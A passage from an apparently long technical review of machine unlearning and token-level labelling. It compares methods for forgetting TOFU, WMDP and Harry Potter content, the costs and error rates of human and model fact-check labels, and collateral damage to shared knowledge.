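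This takes one extra run of the model for each training example, which a developer can do once in advance. Wu and Zhou report up to 32.6% better forgetting. That figure matches one comparison on TOFU, in which they added token selection to a weighted form of gradient ascent on Qwen-3-8B. A score for how readily the model completes the forgotten answers fell from 0.107 to 0.072. Their results also include larger drops, such as from 0.214 to 0.082 for Llama 2 7B with NPO.

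Gains in forgetting were much smaller on WMDP. With NPO on Qwen-3-8B, selection lowered accuracy on the biology questions only from 42.6% to 40.8%. It also preserved more of the model's general ability, with MMLU at 61.6% instead of 57.1%, compared with 66.3% before unlearning. Dangerous knowledge may not be confined to a fifth of the words. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, expect their own word-level method to perform poorly on WMDP for this reason.

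### Learning which words matter

In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) treat a token as important, meaning part of the content to be forgotten, if the model can forget it without getting worse on the coherence data. Training on that data keeps restoring phrases such as "was born in", but not the fictional author's birth year, "1988".

Testing each token separately would mean retraining the model for each one. Their method instead trains a small scorer alongside the model:

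score = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, w is a list of the same length that the scorer learns, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Every token's score starts at one half. Training alternates between updating the model with the scores fixed and updating the scorer with the model fixed. Two extra terms push the scores towards 0 or 1 and keep their average near a share of tokens that the developer chooses. Yüce and colleagues proved that an idealised version finds exactly the right tokens if the developer has chosen the right share and important words separate cleanly from structural ones. In real language, they separate only roughly.

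The scorer adds a few thousand numbers to a model with billions, but finding good settings costs far more than the scorer. Yüce and colleagues made 50 trial runs on TOFU for each method they compared, and one final round of evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the model that judged the answers.

The test compared the scores with Zhou and colleagues' labels, which mark the important words in TOFU's answers. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the learned scores reached 75, entropy reached about 67 or 68, and the comparisons between two assistant models reached between 54 and 63.

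### Correct labels with the wrong loss

Better scores did not always give better unlearning. Yüce and colleagues compared the methods on unlearning 10% of TOFU from a one-billion-weight Llama model. The first number in each row is the reduction in forgotten answers that a judge model could still recover by rephrasing the question or adding related examples. The second is the loss of quality on answers the model should keep. The net score is the first minus the second, apart from rounding. A "saturated" loss is gradient ascent multiplied by a power of the token's probability, so it weakens as the token becomes less likely.

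| Tokens | Forget loss | Forgetting | Damage | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gradient ascent | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Two large assistants | Gradient ascent | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| Two word tables | Gradient ascent | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| Entropy | Gradient ascent | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| Correct labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| All | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| All | NPO | 56.0 | 1.4 | 54.6 |
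| Learned scores | Saturated, adjusted by score | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |
| Correct labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

With plain gradient ascent, even correct word labels did worse than NPO applied to every token, but the same labels more than doubled the net score with the saturated loss. Word labels therefore help a great deal, but only when something keeps the update from growing unchecked.

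Zhou and colleagues had already seen part of this. They asked ChatGPT-4o to list the unwanted words in TOFU's answers and applied NPO only to those. When the task was to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, ordinary NPO cut Llama 2 7B's utility from 0.76 to 0.11, and restricting NPO to the labelled words raised that only to 0.21. The model was losing the harmless words as well, although no part of the loss penalised them. Utility reached 0.67 when they trained directly on the harmless words and replaced NPO with a loss on the unwanted token's score. If that score falls and all the others stay fixed, the other tokens' probabilities rise in proportion, which is exactly TNT's target. Unlike TNT's loss, however, theirs does not hold the other scores fixed.

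The learned scores have a smaller lead in other tests. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, they reached a net score of 91.7, while RMU reached 85.9 after Yüce and colleagues tuned it properly. RMU is an older method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the whole forget text. On RWKU, which covers knowledge about real public figures, the learned scores had the best net result, 58.7, but with a 22.7% loss on neighbouring knowledge.

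The learned scores also need a reasonably large forget set. When the small Llama model was trained to forget only 1% of TOFU, or 40 questions, using them gave a net score of 29.5, compared with 72.2 for preference training that favoured refusals over the original answers. At 10% the order reversed, with 78.1 for the learned scores and 31.6 for the refusals. These are single runs, but they suggest that choosing words helps mainly when there is a lot to remove.

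### Somebody still chooses the text

None of the four automatic methods chooses the forget set. Selective Unlearning cannot train its assistants until somebody has divided the data into what to forget and what to keep, and the learned scorer needs the same division. The other two methods would score the words of any text, good or bad. All four automate the marking of words within an answer, but somebody still has to decide which answers to remove.

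Skipping word labels saves a modest amount of time when the forget set already exists. Zhou and colleagues labelled TOFU with ChatGPT-4o in several minutes. For the larger MUSE collections, they used DistilBERT, a small model that predicts hidden words, and marked the words it got wrong. This took a few hours on one server. Privacy is a stronger reason to avoid such labelling, since it can mean sending another company the text that a person wants deleted.

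The programs are poorly suited to false answers because they find informative words, and a true word can be as informative as a false one. This makes no difference in TOFU, where every fact about a chosen author must be removed. But in the summary about the vaccine, "regulator", "vaccine" and "Friday" are all informative and correct. High entropy at "rejected" would not distinguish it from a correct word that was equally hard to predict. The learned scorer might not select the correct words if the coherence data depended on them, but then somebody would have to supply coherence data that covers the facts of each article.

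None of the four methods was tested on hallucinated or insulting outputs. TNT was tested on both, and it relied on detectors built for those faults. One of these detectors was trained on words that people had labelled.

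## Producing the labels

Checking whether a sentence is true usually takes much longer than recognising an insult, because the labeller has to find a source, locate the right passage and compare it with the sentence. Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) did this for thousands of English and Chinese answers in *ANAH*.

The annotators received a question, a model's answer and reference documents. For each sentence in the answer, they looked for the relevant passage and decided whether it supported the sentence, contradicted it or left it unverifiable. They also wrote a correction where needed. One answer credited the Persian scholar Omar Khayyam with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" and with helping to develop the decimal system. The reference gave the book a different title, which made that sentence a contradiction. The reference had nothing about decimals, so that claim was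 unverifiable.

Each annotator typically spent 20 minutes on an answer, although the answers averaged fewer than three sentences. To save time, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the labels and people correct them. The drafts matched the final labels for 90% of supported sentences, 84% of contradictions and 76% of unverifiable claims. Unverifiable claims may be harder to label because the annotator has to establish that nothing in the documents supports them.

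### A model trained on its own labels

Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH-v2*, used the resulting 12,188 sentences to start a much larger collection. They fine-tuned InternLM2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, to decide whether a sentence states a fact, copy out the relevant part of the reference document and choose a label. This annotator model then helped to train its successors:

1. The annotator labels new answers, processing each sentence several times with some randomness. It keeps the most common label, along with the reference passage that best agrees with the others chosen for that label.
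2. The researchers add these labels to the existing ones and train a new annotator on the whole collection.
3. The new annotator labels the next batch.

For the first new batch, 13 more models answered the original questions, so the annotator saw different mistakes on familiar subjects. The next batch added new topics. The table gives the share of labels that matched human-checked labels in a test.

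| Training data | Labelled sentences | Annotator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-checked labels | 12,188 | 84.9% |
| With answers from 13 more models | 209,241 | 88.2% |
| With new topics | 822,520 | 89.6% |

The final annotator beat GPT-4's accuracy of 87.0% only with both the repeated runs and the gradual retraining. Its accuracy was 86.7% without the repeated runs, and 86.4% when the first annotator labelled all the new data.

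The comparison probably favours GPT-4, because it drafted the test labels and, as Gu and colleagues observe, people tend to leave such drafts unchanged. The smaller model's measured lead therefore probably understates its advantage. But some of GPT-4's mistakes probably remained in the final labels, so neither percentage exactly measures how often the model was right.

The final collection covers about 197,000 answers. Labeling them at 20 minutes each would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. But the annotator still needs a reliable document for every topic. When Ji and colleagues ran an earlier annotator without the documents, its accuracy fell from about 81% to about 60%.

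### Using the labels to reduce hallucination

Gu and colleagues first used their annotator to choose between answers, without fine-tuning the model that wrote them. The model wrote 36 answers to each question from HaluEval, and the annotator picked the one with the lowest share of hallucinated sentences. On a separate automatic test of whether the answers agreed with the reference material, InternLM2-7B's score rose from 25.0% to 37.0%, and Llama 2 7B's rose from 31.3% to 36.0%. Three other measures of agreement improved by only 0.7 to 2.6 points.

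This method generates and checks 36 answers for every question a user asks, and it needs a reference document. A developer who has that document could give it to the model instead. Doing so cut InternLM2-7B's hallucination rate from 87.8% to 19.0% in Gu and colleagues' measurements on their larger collection.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the annotator's labels for training in *Mask-DPO*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write several answers to each of about 8,000 questions, then paired the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences for each question. Training made the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, but it skipped false sentences in the better answer and true sentences in the worse one.

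On questions about new topics, the annotator rated 77.5% of the trained model's sentences as correct, up from 49.2%. On the same test, the model's score on FactScore, a separate automatic measure that counts individual facts, rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. FactScore is stricter, which may explain part of the difference, but the model had probably also learned to write sentences that this annotator accepts. Gu, Zhang and colleagues used FactScore to check for this problem and concluded it was not serious.

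In the model's biographies, the average number of false facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the average number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

Newer methods search the web instead of relying on a document chosen in advance, and label smaller pieces of text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet looks up the names and other specific items in a long answer and marks the unsupported ones. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84% of them. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest models too expensive for large-scale labelling. It has a cheaper model criticise each answer several times, then converts the criticisms into labels for individual tokens. Both projects used the labels to train hallucination detectors, but targeted negative training also requires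 token labels.

### What it costs to check a fact

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives the newest published price for human labels, about $7.50 per claim. Three annotators examined evidence for individual claims in language models' answers. For *DeepFact* (2026), experts and in-house annotators spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims from long research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim, including three rounds of rechecking.

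Models do similar work for much less money. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compared GPT-4o using web search to a cheaper system built from small models. *MUCH* (2025) used two GPT models to label a multilingual collection of claims as correct or incorrect. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimated the cost of having an AI agent check whole articles of machine-written misinformation.

| Source | What was labelled | Who or what labelled it | Time or price |
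|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH | Every sentence of a short answer | One person | 20 minutes per answer |
| DeepFact | A claim in a research report | Experts and in-house annotators | About 25 minutes per claim |
| Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers | A claim in a model's answer | Three people | $7.50 per claim |
| ClaimCheck | A claim | GPT-4o with web search | 3 cents per claim |
| ClaimCheck | A claim | Small models with web search | 1 cent per claim |
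| MUCH | A whole collection of claims | Two GPT models | About $50 in total |
| VEX-Bench | An article by a cheap model | An AI agent with web search | Over 20 cents per article |

A human label costs $7.50, which is 250 times as much as a 3-cent label from GPT-4o. This ratio is rough because the claims differed in difficulty and the human price covers three people's work.

Much of the cost lies in finding the evidence. When two more annotators received the passages that the original annotators had relied on, all the labels agreed for 47 of 50 claims. Searching is also expensive for models, and made up about two thirds of the cost in *VEX-Bench*. Checking an article cost more than 100 times as much as writing it with the cheapest models, which cost about a tenth of a cent.

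### Hateful posts and harmful words

Models can recognise most harmful text without a web search, so labelling it can cost almost nothing. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built ParaDeHate, a collection of 8,276 hateful posts paired with harmless rewrites, for $3.39 in model fees, or about 0.04 cents per pair. GPT-4o-mini wrote each rewrite, then judged whether it kept the original meaning and whether it was still toxic.

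Earlier projects had labelled the 11,905 source posts as hateful, so the price leaves out the work of finding them. GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite 4,103 posts, and a longer prompt recovered only 474 of these. The remaining 3,629 refusals account for every missing post, so the model apparently rejected none of its own rewrites when it checked them.

To compare the model with people, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the toxic sentences in ParaDetox, an older collection with human rewrites, and then trained one small model on each set of rewrites. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites wrote more fluently than the one trained on human rewrites (0.91 against 0.71) but preserved less of the original meaning (0.70 against 0.85). One published example from ParaDeHate turns a string of slurs against a politician into a remark that somebody "did not include additional negative descriptors".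 Another post labeled hateful only complains about people who agree with everything the writer says, which suggests that the earlier labels also contained mistakes.

The FineHarm dataset, introduced in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), labels individual words. It contains about 29,000 prompts and answers, and about 12,800 of the answers are harmful. A language model labelled each sentence, and a simple rule then marked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in every harmful sentence. If the model labelled "Find the victim's email address" as harmful, for example, the rule would mark "email" and "address" along with "victim". These are effectively sentence labels with the small grammatical words removed, and using them for gradient ascent would penalise many harmless words.

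Li and colleagues had tried two more selective methods but rejected both after reading the results. One compared the token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one, and the other asked GPT-4o-mini to make an answer harmless by deleting words. A monitor trained with the rule's labels also identified harmful answers most accurately, but that test scored whole answers, so it gives little evidence that the rule marked the right words.

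They also used the monitor's word scores to fine-tune a model on pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4.1 rated the results for harmlessness from 1 to 10. The model scored 7.2 on emotional harm, compared with 2.6 after ordinary training on the same kind of pairs. But it scored only 3.9 on physical harm, the same as before any training, while ordinary training reached 5.7.

### Using a fifth of the human rewrites

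Using fewer human labels also saves money. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on part of ParaDetox, which contains about 11,000 pairs of toxic sentences and human rewrites. They then gave the model toxic sentences without the rewrites and used reinforcement learning to reward harmless versions that kept the original meaning. The table shows a combined score for harmlessness, meaning and fluency. The human rewrites scored 65.4.

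| Human rewrites used for fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 52.7 |
| 10% | Yes | 68.5 |
| 20% | Yes | 69.6 |
| 40% | Yes | 67.3 |
| All | No | 65.4 |

A small number of human examples made a large difference, and adding more did not help. But the true saving is probably smaller than 80%, because the reward depended on a classifier that Yu and colleagues had trained on the labelled training set to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. If the classifier's harmless examples were the human rewrites, the method used far more than a fifth of those rewrites. The model also remained weak on implied insults, because the training data contained few.

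### The people who read disturbing text

Labelling harmful text can harm the people who do it. Much of the reporting concerns Nairobi, where the American outsourcing company Sama has a major office. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that moderators who had worked on TikTok, Meta's platforms and ChatGPT wanted technology companies to acknowledge the harm to workers. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo) describes how moderating posts and training algorithms at Sama took a heavy psychological toll. Moderating users' posts is a different job from labelling a language model's answers, but both can require people to look at disturbing material for hours.

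Low pay is another long-standing complaint. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes the African workers behind AI models as underpaid, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that this was still true in Kenya a year later. Workers there have begun to organise through the Data Labelers Association. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on content moderators in Nairobi who say the job harmed them.

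Model-made labels could spare people some of this reading, but GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite about 30% of the posts collected for ParaDeHate. Yuan and colleagues attribute the refusals to how harmful the posts were. If a developer needs rewrites of such posts and has no more compliant model, people will have to write them, and they will work mostly with the most harmful posts.

### Errors that a model annotator passes on

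Cheap labels are useful only if enough of them are correct. In published results, one of Ji and colleagues' annotators, a model with 20 billion parameters, passed 139 of 646 contradictory or unverifiable sentences as correct and flagged 80 of 889 correct sentences as hallucinations. Training on such labels would reinforce some false statements and suppress some true ones.

ANAH-v2 is more accurate, but it also produced many more labels. Its earlier annotators, with accuracies of 84.9% and 88.2%, labelled nearly all of the final 822,520 sentences. If they did as well on the new text as on the test, about 100,000 of those labels are wrong, although in some cases they only confused a contradiction with an unverifiable claim. Repeating the labelling and taking the most common result removes occasional errors, but not those the model makes every time.

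False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of a model's citations are invented, and that a checker catches 90% of these but flags 5% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 citations, it would flag 18 invented ones and 49 real ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checkers, found that because of this problem, language models are worth using as checkers in only a few settings, such as where false citations are common or where people review the warnings.

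Researchers therefore still use people to check samples. For *MUCH*, two people labelled 511 claims for comparison with the GPT models. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of its researchers independently labelled a sample of claims. They used up to ten web search results for each claim and marked the claims that the evidence could not settle. The plan for *DeepFact* is for AI agents to do most of the updating of its collection, with experts checking the agents' accuracy from time to time.

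At $7.50 per claim, checking 511 claims would cost about $3,800, far more than the $50 that *MUCH* spent on its automatic labels. The cost of checking doesn't have to grow with the collection. If about 10% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 500 can measure the error rate to within about three percentage points, whether the collection has ten thousand labels or a million. A new language or subject needs a new sample, because an annotator that is reliable on biographies may be unreliable on medicine. Sampling also doesn't correct mistakes outside the sample. A developer who cannot risk suppressing true statements would have to pay people to review every sentence the model flags, and that cost grows with the amount of text.

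## Removing the vocabulary of the Harry Potter books

*OBLIVIATE* presents a way to remove the Harry Potter series from a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights without labelling the seven novels sentence by sentence. Its developers cut the books into 500 documents, listed the names, places and terms that belong to the series, and trained the model to stop producing anything on the list. The vocabulary list therefore serves as the labels. The method also needs coherence data to limit the damage to the model, about three documents for every one to be removed, which offsets part of the saving in labelling.

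### Making the list

GPT-4o compiled the list by finding words in the documents similar to a few examples in its prompt, including "Harry", "Ron", "Hermione", "Hogsmeade" and "Sirius". A developer can run the prompt several times and combine the answers.

OBLIVIATE calls it impractical to list every possible target because the books contain so many characters, places, events and relationships. It also considers simpler programs, but word counts, though quick, often miss distinctive terms, and programs that find names rely on categories fixed in advance. GPT-4o already knows a good deal about the books and can use context, although its lists vary from run to run and it can miss subtle expressions.

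GPT-4o took about 26 seconds to make the list for 400 documents from WMDP, the collection on biological and cyber attacks. The entire unlearning process took 991 seconds, compared with 511 seconds for gradient ascent on the same task.

The developers decided against marking the unwanted tokens in each sentence, as word-level methods do. They argue that this takes too much work for large amounts of text, that the right tokens can be hard to identify, and that leaving out individual words may disrupt the meaning of a sentence. The first objection is weak, because Wu and Zhou need only one extra run of the model for each training example, so the extra computation grows in proportion to the text, as it does for training anyway. The concern about accuracy is stronger. Wu and Zhou warn that their scores may be less precise where a pronoun carries the meaning instead of a noun, and novels use many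 pronouns.

### The masked loss

At each position in the books, the method produces a masked distribution by setting the probabilities of the listed tokens to zero and rescaling the rest, as targeted negative training does for marked words. For example, after the text "The best friend of Harry Potter is", every listed token has zero probability of coming next.

| Next token | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
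| Ron | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hermione | 0.20 | 0 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| his | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Training then moves the model towards the masked distribution by minimising the KL divergence:

masked loss = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over every token v

P is the masked distribution and Q is the model's own distribution. In this example the loss starts at 1.61. Where the listed tokens have a total probability of 1%, the loss starts at 0.01, so the passages without names should contribute almost nothing.

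The paper describes the masking as "zeroing out logits", where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A token with a score of zero would still have some probability, because the conversion raises e to the power of the score, and e⁰ is 1. The stated aim of zero probability requires a score of minus infinity.

Targeted negative training removes a word only where an annotator has marked it, but here "Ron" is unwanted at every position in the books. The loss was as destructive as gradient ascent, although it should in theory do little damage because it preserves the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. Only the coherence data prevented the model from collapsing.

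### Three documents for every one removed

The method uses three kinds of coherence data and calls for as many documents of each kind as the forget set contains. For the books, that means 500 of each, or 1,500 in total.

The "generic" documents resemble the books. For each of the 500 pieces, GPT-4o writes four stories of similar length, under instructions not to reuse its characters, places or events. A program then keeps the story that scores highest on BM25, a standard measure of how closely the words of two texts match.

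The second kind is documents in other styles, such as historical or contemporary novels, meant to preserve the model's general ability to handle fiction. If the forget set isn't narrative, the developers think shuffling the tokens of the generic documents is enough.

The third kind is encyclopedic text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It should preserve the model's knowledge of facts such as J. K. Rowling being a British writer.

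Two further losses use this material. The distillation loss relies on two teacher models, one trained on the generic documents and the other on the documents in other styles. It penalises the squared difference between the new model's token scores and the teachers' scores. The world-fact loss is the cross-entropy between the new model's predictions on encyclopedic text and the original model's. The total is:

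L = masked loss + 0.2 × distillation loss + 0.7 × world-fact loss

The developers chose the two weights by trying several combinations. Too much distillation made the model forget less. With weights of 2.0 and 0.2, the model still answered 57.8% of two-option questions about the books correctly, compared with 49.6% with the chosen weights.

As written, the distillation formula compares the new model's scores on a passage from the books with the teachers' scores on a different document. This would train the model to respond to Harry Potter text as if it were some other text. That is closer to Yao and colleagues' mismatch loss, which pairs harmful prompts with unrelated answers, than to ordinary coherence training.

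The amount of coherence data grows in proportion to the forget set. The series runs to about a million words, so if GPT-4o's stories match the originals in length, it has to write about four million words, and the method discards three million of them. The developers give no running time for the books because the time spent finding the generic and other-style documents was too hard to estimate. The 991 seconds for WMDP are therefore a poor guide to how long a job will take if it starts without suitable coherence data.

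It is not known how much coherence data the method needs. The published experiments remove whole kinds of this data but do not vary the number of documents, so the three-to-one ratio is a design choice. A developer might get the same result with 300 generic documents, or might need 5,000.

### What the model lost and kept

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the books and on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

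| Version | Books, four options | Books, two options | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.58 | 62.11 | 46.38 | 4.02 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.40 | 49.88 | 26.89 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 30.69 | 60.16 | 44.92 | 2.97 |
| Masked loss only | 25.67 | 49.96 | 26.97 | 1.00 |
| Masked and world-fact losses | 24.70 | 49.96 | 40.41 | 4.09 |
| Masked and distillation losses | 25.02 | 50.04 | 44.24 | 3.37 |
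| OBLIVIATE, all three losses | 25.83 | 49.64 | 45.64 | 4.11 |

OBLIVIATE reduced accuracy on questions about the books to the level of guessing, while the MMLU score fell by less than a point. The fluency score rose slightly, but this is probably not a real improvement, since the ratings varied much more than the original model's.

Without coherence data, the masked loss did as much damage as gradient ascent, so the coherence losses account for nearly all the difference between 26.97 and 45.64 on MMLU. The distillation loss was meant to preserve fluency, but used alone it gave a better MMLU score than the world-fact loss, which was meant to preserve general knowledge. The world-fact loss alone gave better fluency.

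The experiments on the books did not include gradient ascent with the same coherence data, which would have been a fairer comparison. On TOFU, the collection about invented authors, NPO with ordinary training on coherence data performed similarly to OBLIVIATE. When the developers removed 10% of the authors, a statistical test found no significant difference between either model's answers and those of a model never trained on those authors. Utility was 63.3 for NPO and 62.4 for OBLIVIATE. A list of words may therefore matter less than good coherence data.

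Another measurement shows that the model lost much more than the listed words. The developers added up the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens in each document. The average total fell from 2,560 to 7.45. A probability cannot exceed one, so the documents have at least 2,560 tokens on average, and the new model gives the correct next token an average probability below 0.3%. Names make up a small part of a novel, so the model must also have stopped predicting words like "the" and "said" when given a passage from the books, although the masked loss was meant not to affect them.

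One possible cause is that names such as "Hogsmeade" enter the list as fragments that also occur in ordinary words. The coherence data can restore those words in other texts, but apparently not in the books.

The new model's output can be fluent but false, as with NPO's invented author. When the prompt said that the house-elf Dobby gained his freedom on receiving a gift, the model completed the sentence with "A large sum of money from a wealthy donor", though in the books the gift is a sock. On highly sensitive prompts, the model sometimes produced gibberish or nothing at all.

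Further training also restored some of the suppressed knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions, OBLIVIATE cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, another open model, from 64.4% to 26.9%. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set then raised it to 49.2%. The other methods in the same test ended higher, between 51.3% and 57.2%.

The method forgot better with larger forget sets. On TOFU, the same statistical test easily detected the difference from a retrained model when the developers removed 1% of the authors, but not when they removed 10%, and utility was less than two points lower at 10%. The coherence data also grew tenfold, so this is evidence that the method can handle more text when a developer supplies more coherence data too.

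### Innocent uses of a suppressed word

Sirius is also a star, and Harry is also the name of a prince and an American president. The list gives no context, so the model can learn the difference only from its training texts, by suppressing "Harry" in the books and keeping it elsewhere.

The generic stories in the coherence data resemble the books most closely, but GPT-4o's instructions exclude the books' characters and places, so these stories contain few examples of a Harry other than Harry Potter. That leaves the novels in other styles and the encyclopedia to protect uses of the vocabulary unrelated to the books, and they can do so only where the sampled texts include such uses.

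The OBLIVIATE paper gives a few examples as evidence that forgetting depends on context. After unlearning WMDP, the model gave a blank answer to "How to build a computer virus at home". When the prompt left out "virus", it replied that it would buy all the parts and needed a detailed guide. The word "computer" alone did not produce a blank, but the reply barely answers the question. A few chosen prompts cannot show how often the model fails on harmless ones.

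Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically with other methods in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made a small Llama model forget the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, then asked it questions that used words from that topic in unrelated ways. For example, they asked for the depth of Challenger Deep, in the Pacific Ocean, and which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L to the second question, but the model trained with NPO answered C.

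The original model got 70% of these questions right. After training on an older dataset in which "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set, it scored 42% with gradient ascent plus ordinary training on coherence data, 58% with NPO, and 56% with RMU, the older method that scrambles internal representations. Only Peleg and colleagues' method, which trains the model to refuse questions about the disaster, kept the score at 70%. None of these methods uses a vocabulary list, so suppressing a topic can damage the model's handling of the topic's words even when no loss targets those words wherever they appear.

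Peleg and colleagues repaired much of the damage using a new training set with better coherence data, including harmless uses of the topic's words, questions with the same form as the forgotten ones, and facts at varying distances from the disaster. With gradient ascent, the average score on everything the model should retain rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% before unlearning, and the model forgot more reliably. With NPO, the model also forgot far better, but the retained score fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%. Since the new set differed in several ways, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the harmless uses.

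For the Harry Potter books, a developer could add sentences about Prince Harry and the star Sirius. Writing these would take little work for five names, but the work grows with the list, and someone has to know which entries have another meaning.

In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) attribute such side effects to training against the unwanted answer itself. They found that existing methods distort the probabilities of the target tokens even in unrelated contexts. An attacker can also use unnaturally low probabilities to uncover a secret, by looking for the option the model avoids among several. OBLIVIATE shows no sign of this on the two-option questions about the books, where consistently avoiding the right answer would have pushed accuracy well below 50%.

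Their alternative trains the model on its own answers, without using the correct one. For each question to be forgotten, the model generates several answers, a scoring rule gives higher scores to those least like its original answer, and the model trains on the selected one. Repeating this gradually shifts the model away from its original answer, while ordinary training on other questions preserves its other knowledge. The method needs a list of questions rather than words, so someone would have to think of the questions that a reader of the seven novels might ask.

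### Facts that appear in several documents

The books also contain facts found in other sources. King's Cross is a real London station, and Nicolas Flamel, the alchemist in the first book, was a real person in medieval Paris. Much of the information a model has about Harry himself probably comes from reviews, film pages and encyclopedias. A model retrained without the seven novels would still be able to identify him, so fine-tuning that lowers a model's score to the level of guessing probably removes more than the influence of the books.

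Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to measure what happens to shared facts. It contains profiles of 120 fictional professors in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more of its own. When a developer removes one document, the model should forget the 12 professors unique to it and keep everything else, including the 60 who appear in every document.

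Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights on all five documents, then applied nine unlearning methods to one of them. The table covers six of these methods. The first three columns measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, out of 100, and the last is its average score on six general tests.

| Version | Only in removed document | Shared | Only in other documents | General tests |
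|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with ordinary training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Subtracting weight changes | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

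No method came close to the retrained model. The methods that removed most of the knowledge about the unique professors also removed about half of the shared knowledge. Compared with the retrained model, eight of the nine methods damaged shared facts more than facts found only in the other documents, and RMU damaged both about equally.

Ordinary training on coherence data did not prevent this, even though that data consisted of the other four documents, which describe all 60 shared professors. One part of the objective made an answer less likely while another made it more likely. OBLIVIATE's coherence data offers less protection because it consists of generic stories without the books' characters, places and events.

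Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass through the data in which the score for facts in the other documents fell below 70, so every method had to do some damage before it stopped. Stopping earlier would have preserved more of those facts but also left more of the unwanted knowledge. The professors are invented, and the model learned about them in a short round of fine-tuning, so the results may differ for knowledge from a model's original training.

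After gradient ascent, the model scored 48 points below the retrained model on shared knowledge, but its average on the general tests was only about three points lower. OBLIVIATE's good MMLU score therefore doesn't rule out considerable damage to its knowledge of facts that the books share with other sources.

Jeung and colleagues did not test OBLIVIATE, but its first step would be hard to apply correctly to DUSK. The document to be removed describes 72 professors, 60 of whom also appear elsewhere, but it does not indicate which ones. If GPT-4o listed every professor's name, five sixths of the names would belong to people the model should remember. To avoid this, developers would have to compare the document with the rest of the training data, which many of them cannot see.

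The damage also depends on how strongly a fact is connected to others inside the model, which *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts most easily. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, those facts were the least likely to survive in all eight combinations of subject and model. The paper attributes this to repeated changes to the weights that many facts share. After Who's Harry Potter, an earlier method that replaces the books' distinctive terms with generic ones, well-connected facts were still easier to recall, but by a smaller margin.

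Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, varying how much of the training confined biology to its own small part of the network, and then removed biology from each model. With two unlearning methods, the models that kept biology most separate lost about four times less on other subjects for the same amount of forgetting. With a third method, the difference was only 1.3 times, and the margins of error overlapped.

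The models had only 254 million weights, and the special training may have changed more than the separation of subjects. Still, the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so shared structure is a likely cause of the damage. But the remedy has to be applied during the original training, so it can't help a developer who wants to remove seven novels from a finished Llama model.

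## Removing up to 3.3 million tokens of news

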